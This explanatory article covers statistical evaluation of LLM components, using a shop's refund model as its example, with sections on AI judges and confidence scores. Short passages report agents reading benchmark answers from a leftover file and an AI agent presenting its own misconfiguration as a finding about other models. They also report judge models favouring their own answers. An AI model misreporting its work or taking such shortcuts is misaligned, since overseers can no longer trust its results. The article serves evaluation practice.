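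Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise with fewer runs. In a true-or-false version of the same example, temperature zero makes the component certain to pass every question it had a better than even chance of passing, and certain to fail every other question. This removes the differences between runs but triples *V* from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same, and rerunning can no longer reduce it. A test at temperature zero also measures a different component from the one customers use, unless the shop uses that setting in operation.

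Different cases can be related too. Ten complaints about one badly made coat will tend to pass or fail together, as will ten rewordings of one complaint. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and a clustered standard error allows for the correlation within each cluster. Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ordinary formula gave 0.44. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, the clustered figure was nearly twice the ordinary one.

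Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. To avoid this, the paper estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, instead of single answers. The statistical methods are old, and free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now applies them to test results.

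### Comparing two versions

If an engineer edits the component's instructions and the new version passes 198 of the same 200 cases, up from 192, treating the two scores as results from separate samples would waste information. Both versions were tested on the same requests, and many of the same ones were probably hard for both. In a paired comparison, the engineer compares the two versions' results on each case and counts how many changed.

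If the edit fixed six cases and broke none, the evidence that it helped is fairly good. If the edit made no real difference, each changed case would be equally likely to change in either direction, and all six would go the same way only 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3.1%, of the time. But the totals would also be 192 and 198 if the edit fixed eight cases and broke two. That would be weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven among ten changes happens by chance 10.9% of the time.

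Pairing requires no extra runs when both versions have already run on the same cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that it can make differences several times smaller detectable. But *evalci* notes that one model's results can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. It is therefore sensible to run the old version twice first, to see how many cases change by chance.

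A team can also work out beforehand whether its test is big enough. In one of Miller's examples, a team needs about 969 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, even with paired comparison and no variation between runs. In another example, with 198 questions and a good deal of variation between runs, answering each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even 7.5 points is nearly twice the refund component's error rate.

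Testing many edits also makes a false alarm more likely. If an engineer tests 20 edits that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that at least one looks like a real change is about 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to any number of models and applies them to six models that answered the same 1,497 questions. Claims that one model outranked another held up only when the analysis allowed for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons.

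### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k and pass^k help show how failures are distributed, which an average pass rate doesn't. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. Testers then average each measure over the tasks.

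Consistency can also have its own score, (2*p* − 1)², averaged over the tasks. It is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. The table shows how differently two systems with the same 90% average can behave.

| System | Average | At least one of 8 runs | All 8 runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | Over 99.99% | 43% | 0.64 |
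| 90% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate eight solutions and keep one that passes the tests. It is misleading for refunds, because there is no similar test to identify the right decision among eight attempts. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success in all *k* runs, which is closer to what people expect of a dependable service.

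On an ordinary day the shop decides each request once, so both kinds of system would cost it the same. They differ when customers try again. Suppose the component has a 4% chance of approving an undeserved refund each time it runs. If a customer sends such a request eight times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.96^8, or 28%.

These measures are unreliable when there are only a few runs. A task that passes five times out of five may still fail one time in ten over many runs. The consistency score is also too high on average, by 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* for *K* runs, because a few runs can agree by luck. For example, a fair coin should score 0, but scores 0.2 on average when tossed five times.

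### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the consistency score and 11 other measures to agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted the 26 tasks without known errors from the airline part of *τ-bench*.

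The researchers planned to run every task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations, to imitate how people type. In other runs they injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into the agents' tools, or changed the names of data fields and the format of dates. They asked the agents to rate their own confidence, and used a language model to look for broken rules.

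Consistency was mediocre. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over the two sets of tasks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents were less consistent on the open-ended questions. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on *τ-bench*.

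These figures replace those in the preprint, whose formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree. The researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake. The range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, the team's post about the preprint, predates the correction. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file left in their working directory or from copies online, and they closed both routes for the final version.

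Rewording lowered the agents' accuracy more than technical faults did. The study measures robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The agents' average scores for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. For faults, eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00 after rounding.

However, the fault test exposed agents to few faults. The researchers' code started a fault in 20% of tool calls, then gave each of those calls three chances to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. High scores on this test are weak evidence that an agent can cope with an unreliable payment service. On *τ-bench*, the most common rule violation was a money error, such as refunding the wrong amount.

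### Has reliability improved?

The study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and ranges from 0.69 for the lowest-ranked agent to 0.87 for the highest. Most of that difference comes from predictability, which depends on the agents' stated confidence and is 0.43 for the lowest-ranked agent and 0.84 for the highest.

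The consistency score makes progress look smaller than it was, because a model can also score well by failing a task every time. Princeton University's dashboard pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show the effect. Their figures fit three runs per task exactly, but do not fit five. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. The last column gives the number of tasks that each model solved every time, calculated from these figures by assuming three runs per task.

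| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 of 26 |

The consistency scores are close together because the models had mixed results on seven, six and five tasks respectively. But Claude 3 Haiku's consistent results were mostly failures, and GPT-5.5's were mostly successes. A customer would call that a large improvement in reliability. "Small improvements" is a poor description of the last column, although the researchers are right that some inconsistency remains, and their finding about GAIA is more worrying.

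These results are imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and its consistency differs from GPT-5.2's by a single task. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each set, and another might give different results. Running the agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

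### Would better models make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that current agents are far from that. They are replying to the objection that engineers could just measure accuracy and wait for models to become capable enough to be reliable. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, engineers can fix those failures or keep those tasks away from it. They can't do that if it fails on different tasks from run to run.

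The reply is convincing at 90% accuracy, where the chance of eight successes in a row can be from 43% to 90%, but it weakens well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 99%, the range is only 92% to 99%, and the consistency score can't fall below 0.96. The reply also depends on the failures being identifiable, and the shop can't avoid a consistent fault like the miscounted return period until someone notices it.

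Robustness is a better reason to keep separate measures. A model might answer every question in a test set correctly and still fail when customers phrase their requests differently. Consistency is also undesirable in some jobs. The researchers give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time.

### What to report

To make such results easier to judge, Ortin's *SafeLLM4SE*, from September 2026, asks evaluators to report separately how well the system performs on average, how much its performance varies between runs, and how precisely they have estimated its performance. Ortin also asks for the number of runs and the rule for stopping, the exact model version and settings, the prompts, the date, the version of the test and the number of tokens used. The date matters because a supplier can change a model without changing its name.

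Ortin also suggests letting the results determine the number of runs. The evaluator sets a minimum number of runs and a target width for the confidence interval, then adds runs until the interval reaches that width or the budget is used up. A stable system needs fewer runs than an erratic one. The evaluator must not stop as soon as the preferred version is ahead, because almost any version will be ahead at some point by luck.

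Ortin demonstrates the method on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at a deliberately high temperature. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the target after 30 complete runs and averaged 93.4%, with an interval of 92.9% to 93.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, needed 67 runs and averaged 82.4%.

Those narrow intervals cover only reruns of the same 164 problems, as Ortin notes, but an engineer choosing a model wants to know how it will do on other problems. Gemini's scores varied little between runs, so by Miller's formula most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems. The formula gives a margin of about 3.2 points either way for similar new problems, compared with 0.4 for reruns. Gemini's 11-point lead is large enough to hold up under the wider margin, but a two-point lead might not be.

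## Can a second AI model check the first?

The shop needs about 1,500 hand-labelled cases to know its error rate to within a percentage point, and needs new results after every significant change. Many teams give some of this work to an AI judge, a model that grades or checks another model's output. A judge can read every refund decision and usually costs far less per decision than a clerk.

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. Some of them now use one AI to check another, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI-generated insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. GWI sells survey data, so it stands to gain from doubts about AI-generated insight. The article's headline calls the practice "an accident waiting to happen", which is fair if nobody has measured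 how many errors the checking model catches.

### How a judge works

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with special instructions. The shop's judge would receive the customer's message, the order record, the refund policy and the component's decision. Its instructions would define what counts as a mistake and require a verdict of "pass" or "flag", with a reason.

Many judges give a score instead. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), four models scored 70 research proposals from 1 to 5 on six criteria, then ranked the proposals that addressed the same question. A list of such criteria is called a rubric. Engineers can give the judge the whole rubric at once or ask about each criterion separately. The research institute RAND compared five methods, including these two. Separate questions suit refund checks, because "the amount doesn't match the order" is easier to act on than a score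 of 2.

A judge that scores in whole numbers often gives many answers the same score. Engineers can get finer scores by using the probability the judge assigns to each possible score. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a study from the GPT-4 era, averaged the five possible scores, weighting each by its probability. If a judge assigns 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the result is 4.4.

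Judging is much easier when the judge is given a reference answer. It then only has to decide whether "Your $50 refund is on its way" means the same as the stored reply, without working out what the customer is owed. But reference answers exist only for test cases, so a judge checking live requests has to interpret the policy itself.

Engineers can also show the judge two answers and ask which is better. This works well for comparing two versions of a component, but the better of two answers may still be wrong.

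### Biases and inconsistency

When a model compares two items, their order can affect its verdict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Swapping the proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of queries. Even after Baig and colleagues did this, the models most sensitive to order tended to score worse. Sensitivity to order may therefore be a sign that a model is a poor judge in general.

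Judges also tend to favour longer answers. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared a GPT-4 model's answers with its own standard ones. The model won 23% of the comparisons when told to be concise and 64% when told to be verbose. Adjusting statistically for length removed most of the difference. Those models are old, but any team can repeat the test by padding some answers and checking whether the scores rise.

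A preference for AI-written text is harder to interpret. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, described in the newsletter *AI Research Briefs*, GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones 87–88% of the time, and AI-written scientific abstracts 77% of the time. GPT-4 could be biased toward AI-written text, or the AI-written texts could have been better.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers to test whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are right. For capable models, much of the preference was justified in this way. When they were wrong, though, stronger models showed more bias towards their own answers than weaker models did. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced the bias. A preference for its own wrong answer doesn't prove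 that a judge favours itself, since it may find the question hard. A fairer test is to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one and see whether the preference disappears.

Judges also give different scores to the same output on different runs, as Airbnb found with its grading model. Saberidokht contrasts a stable case, scored between 0.78 and 0.81 over five runs, with an unstable one, scored between 0.45 and 0.88. Repeated runs are a good way to find the unstable cases. Taking a majority vote is less useful, because it returns the judge's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a judge approves a particular bad refund 80% of the time, a vote among 99 runs will almost certainly approve it.

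### What a judge would do for the shop

Suppose the shop's judge passes 95% of the right outputs and flags 70% of the wrong ones. The component's 10,000 daily decisions then divide as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right output | 9,120 | 480 | 9,600 |
| Wrong output | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 9,240 | 760 | 10,000 |

The judge is useful because only 1.3% of the outputs it passes are wrong, compared with 4% of all outputs, and a clerk could check the 760 it flags for $1,140 a day. But 480 of the 760 are false alarms, because correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones. A clerk who finds nothing wrong with most of the flagged outputs may stop looking carefully.

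The judge's own accuracy is misleading. Its verdict is correct for 9,400 of the 10,000 outputs, or 94%, but a judge that passed everything would be correct for 96% and catch no errors. A team should instead report the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs the judge flags, and the share of right outputs it passes.

### Correcting the pass rate

The judge passes 92.4% of the outputs, but 96% are right. The shop can recover the true figure if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the true share of right outputs, *s* the share of right outputs that the judge passes, and *t* the share of wrong outputs that it flags. The judge passes some right outputs and some wrong ones, so the observed pass rate *q* is

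*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*).

With the shop's figures, this is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.924. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1),

which is 0.624 / 0.65, or 0.96. Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which they use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator also shows how much information the judge provides. At 0.65, a one-point improvement in the component's accuracy raises the observed pass rate by only 0.65 points. If *s* and *t* added up to 1, the judge would pass right and wrong outputs equally often, and no formula could recover the component's accuracy from its verdicts.

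The shop can't get *s* and *t* from the judge alone. Someone has to decide which outputs in a sample are right, then compare those decisions with the judge's. The sample must include outputs that the judge passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones would reveal its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in *s*. Suppose a clerk labels 500 random outputs, at a cost of $750, and finds 480 right and 20 wrong. The estimate of *s* could then be off by about two points either way. If *s* is 97%, the formula gives an accuracy of 93.1% for the component, or nearly 700 mistakes a day. If *s* is 93%, it gives 99.0%, or fewer than 100 mistakes. The estimate of *t* is even rougher because it is based on only 20 cases, but it matters less here because wrong outputs are rare.

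The clerk's 500 labels alone would put the accuracy between about 94% and 97%, so the corrected figure is less precise than the labels it depends on. The correction becomes useful on later days, when the judge reads another 10,000 decisions and nobody has labelled any. If the observed pass rate falls from 92.4% to 91.1%, the formula implies that the component's accuracy has fallen by two points. This holds only while *s* and *t* stay the same. They may change if either model changes, or if the component starts making a kind of mistake that the judge is bad at spotting.

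### Would two judges be better?

The judge misses 30% of the wrong outputs, or 120 a day. Suppose the shop adds another judge that also misses 30%, and flags an output if either judge objects. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, which is 36 wrong outputs a day. If they miss exactly the same outputs, the added judge catches nothing the first one missed, and the total stays at 120.

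Most pairs of judges will fall somewhere in between, depending on how often one misses an error that the other missed. If that happens 60% of the time, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, of the errors, which is 72 wrong outputs a day. Independent judges also raise more false alarms, because they wrongly flag different outputs. If each flags 5% of the right outputs, the two together flag 9.75%, and false alarms rise from 480 to 936 a day.

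The evidence suggests that engineers shouldn't assume a second model's errors will be independent of the first's. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such parts. Using a model from another company may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On data from one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong options at random on a four-option question, they would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

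These figures come from models answering questions, not checking answers, so they don't measure the overlap between two judges. But they do suggest that a judge might miss a mistake it would have made itself, and a model rating its own answer is the extreme case.

If the component counts the return period from the order date, a judge built on the same model and given the same loosely worded policy could easily make the same mistake. The shop would do better to give the judge the exact rule and the delivery date, and ask it to calculate the number of days. For this mistake, a few lines of ordinary code would be better still, because the check wouldn't depend on a model's interpretation of the policy.

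A team can measure the overlap by running both judges on outputs that people have found to be wrong. Among 100 wrong outputs, independent judges would both miss about nine and judges with identical blind spots would both miss 30, so 100 are enough to tell the two cases apart. But finding them takes a lot of labelling when errors are rare. At a 4% error rate, the shop would have to label about 2,500 random outputs, at a cost of $3,750. It could instead plant errors in correct outputs, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

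### Where judges do well and where they do badly

Judges are most dependable on questions whose answers they can work out or check. Chen and colleagues found that models better at answering such questions were also better at judging answers to them. A judge that can run a program or look up an order has evidence beyond its own impression of the text. Many refund questions can be checked this way, such as whether the refund exceeds the price paid.

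Open-ended quality is much harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Scores from other researchers matched these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%.

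Someone guessing on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so nearly all the models were indistinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, though both are among the leading models on general tests of agents. A team therefore can't assume that a model that does well at agent tasks will also judge open-ended work well.

The comparison with people is less clear than 60% against 77% suggests. The researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time before discussion, when low-confidence preferences were included. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader calculated that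 the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, so its score might also rise further with more time.

Each proposal answered a question, and the rubric told judges not to focus on how well it did so, but the models focused on it anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, the question appeared to drive 42% of their verdicts, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the judge's input raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs concerned. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it matched the researchers on only about a quarter of those 18. Leaving material out is therefore safer than telling a judge to ignore it. The shop's judge probably shouldn't see the component's polished explanation of why a refund is justified.

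The research group Epoch AI found similar limits when it had models do its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round with older models, in which the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that called for judgement.

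The earlier round also shows what a judge can miss if it reads only the final report. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' replies too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The claim was plausible and the number was accurate, so a judge would have had little to object to in the report alone. With access to the runs, it could have found the empty replies and the limit that caused them.

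## What does a confidence score tell an engineer?

A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely an output is to be right. If the refund component's score were low on most of its 400 daily mistakes and high on nearly everything else, a clerk could check the low-scoring decisions and let the rest through. Engineers can get such a score in five main ways.

| Source | How to compute it | What it needs | Extra cost |
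|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities of the tokens the model chose | A supplier that shares them | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a phrase | Only a prompt | A few tokens or one short call |
| Agreement | Run the request several times and take the share of runs that give the most common answer | Sampling above temperature zero | A full call for every extra run |
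| Semantic entropy | Group repeated answers by meaning and measure how spread out the groups are | Sampling, and a way to compare meanings | The extra runs plus the comparisons |
| Trained predictor | Train another model to predict which outputs are wrong | Labelled outputs, and often access to the model's internals | Labelling beforehand, then almost none |

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compares most of these methods and concludes that only stated confidence is practical for agents built on commercial interfaces. Suppliers hide the model's internals, and running every step of a long task several times is slow and expensive. Repeated runs are less of a problem for the shop, whose component makes one decision per request.

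### Token probabilities

The model computes a probability for each token anyway, so this score takes almost no extra computation. Suppliers that share it usually send its natural logarithm, called a log probability. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google guide for developers, has a model classify a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" gets a log probability of −0.0214, which is a probability of 97.9% (*e*^−0.0214). "Positive" gets 0.8% and "Negative" 0.4%. Dong suggests accepting only answers above a threshold such as 90%, or sending a case to a person when the top two options are close.

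The output's probability is a suitable confidence score for the refund decision, which is one of three words. It is less suitable for the message to the customer, because any one wording of an apology can have a low probability even when the refund decision has a high one. It can also mislead when the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. The decision then tends to follow from the reasoning, so its probability can be near 100% even if the reasoning is wrong.

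Many current models don't provide token probabilities. When a developer asked about them in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, the reply was that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns them. Microsoft's documentation lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes an error message to the same effect. A team that builds its review process on token probabilities may lose them when it upgrades to a newer model.

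### Asking the model, and asking it again

A language model's confidence score depends heavily on how the engineer asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. If the three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in roughly the same order. The rank correlations between pairs of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

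Of the 15,000 confidence scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in 26.8% of those cases the model then passed. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure should never pass. These models have at most 7 billion parameters and date from 2024, and larger ones may be more consistent. The shop should still settle on one format and test it again after any change of wording.

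Measuring agreement between repeated runs avoids the question of wording, but a component can repeat a mistake as reliably as a right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from three OpenAI models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in only 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them, although the two models had similar overall accuracy. Greater agreement went with more right answers in all 12 of Ding's comparisons, but the correlation never reached 0.6.

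Simple agreement also breaks down for free text, where ten runs may give ten different texts. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model. If a share *p*<sub>j</sub> of the runs falls in group *j*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> ln *p*<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose the shop generates ten replies to one customer. Seven offer $50, two refuse and one offers $25, all in different words. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, the maximum for ten replies. If the replies are grouped by meaning, the entropy falls to 0.80, and it would be zero if all ten offered $50. The score depends on accurate grouping, since a model that treats "$50" and "$25" as the same offer would hide the disagreement between them.

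### Training a predictor

A trained predictor learns from labelled outputs which ones tend to be wrong. One common kind, called a probe, uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request, so the team has to run the model itself. The shop could instead train a predictor on data it already records, such as the delivery time and the length of the customer's message.

Of the five sources, a predictor trained on labelled decisions is the most likely to expose the component that counts the return period from the order date. It could learn that refusals after slow deliveries are often wrong, provided the labelled decisions include enough of them. Token probability and stated confidence would probably both be high for the component's wrong refusals.

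### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of outputs that are correct. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 80% of the outputs scored at 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An engineer sorts the outputs into bands by score, then averages the gap between each band's mean score and its accuracy, weighting each band by its share of the outputs:

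ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − mean score<sub>b</sub>|.

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of outputs in band *b* and *N* is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and what happened:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the score for output *i*, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. Zero is perfect for both measures.

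Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*p*<sub>right</sub> > *p*<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ P(*p*<sub>right</sub> = *p*<sub>wrong</sub>).

A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5.

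Suppose the refund component reports 96% confidence for every decision. It is right 96% of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but engineers can't use the score to tell which decisions are wrong. The table compares this score with two others, which both rank the same 1,000 decisions below the other 9,000. Accuracy is 69% in the lower group and 99% in the upper one, so the total is still 400 mistakes.

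| Score reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mistakes among the 1,000 lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% for everything | 0 | 0.038 | 0.50 | About 40, by luck |
| 99% for 9,000 and 69% for 1,000 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.85 | 310 |
| 60% for 9,000 and 20% for 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.191 | 0.85 | 310 |

A clerk choosing what to check would do equally well with the second or third score, although the third is badly calibrated. An accountant estimating tomorrow's losses would do well with the first or second, but the third would lead to an estimate of about 4,400 mistakes a day.

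The Brier score reflects both qualities. It equals a calibration term, minus resolution, plus *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the overall accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each band's accuracy and the overall accuracy. For the second score, resolution is 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.27², or 0.0081, which accounts for the whole improvement over the constant score. When errors are rare, even a constant score has a low Brier score, so a fair way to judge a value such as 0.038 is to compare it with *a*(1 − *a*).

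Ghosh and colleagues show how calibration error can mislead an engineer who uses it to choose a confidence score. On the 842 questions for which they had every kind of score, stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error than agreement over ten runs, 0.037 against 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. The Princeton study of agents likewise found that calibration had improved more than discrimination.

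Stated confidence also ranked last in other tests on small models. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found an average AUROC of 0.820 for a score read from the answer's first token, 0.793 for agreement in meaning and 0.700 for stated confidence. The first-token score needs only one run. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports 0.805 for a probe on another small model, 0.701 for a token-probability score and 0.554 for stated confidence.

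Some of a probe's success may come from detecting hard questions. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. This is encouraging for teams without access to a model's internals, because the classifier doesn't need that access.

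### Correcting the numbers

Engineers can often repair poor calibration with held-out data, which are labelled cases not used to build the component. The simplest repair is a lookup table. If the component was right on 85% of the held-out cases that it scored above 95%, the software reports 85% for any score in that band.

Temperature scaling adjusts the reported probabilities with the same operation that controls sampling. The engineer divides the model's raw scores by one fixed number, the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities match the held-out results. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) chose the temperature on 1,000 questions and ran their experiments on another 1,000. Platt scaling, a similar method, fits an S-shaped curve from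 scores to outcomes and also works on stated confidence.

These corrections change the scores without ranking the outputs any better, so they can't fix a score that doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones. Fitting them also requires examples of wrong outputs. The 500 decisions that the shop's clerk labelled to test the judge contain only about 20 mistakes, too few to estimate the error rate well in any one band of scores.

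### Guarantees and abstention

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to give a guarantee. Suppose the shop has 99 labelled requests. For each one, it records a miss value, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct decision. It takes the 90th smallest of these values, say 0.70. For each new request, the software keeps every decision with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%. If the model gives 65% to approving, 33% to refusing and 2% to escalating, the software keeps the first two and a clerk chooses between them. If approving gets 98%, it is the only decision left and the software can act on it.

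If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the kept set will contain the right decision at least 90% of the time. The new request's miss value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* labelled cases and an allowed miss rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest miss value, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up to a whole number. This works even if the model's probabilities are bad, but bad probabilities produce large sets, and a set that contains every possible decision doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

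The 90% is an average over all requests. Sets with two decisions are more likely to include the right one, so sets with a single decision, which are the ones the software acts on, may be wrong more than 10% of the time. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead describes a system that either gives one answer or abstains, with a method that controls the error rate among the answers it gives.

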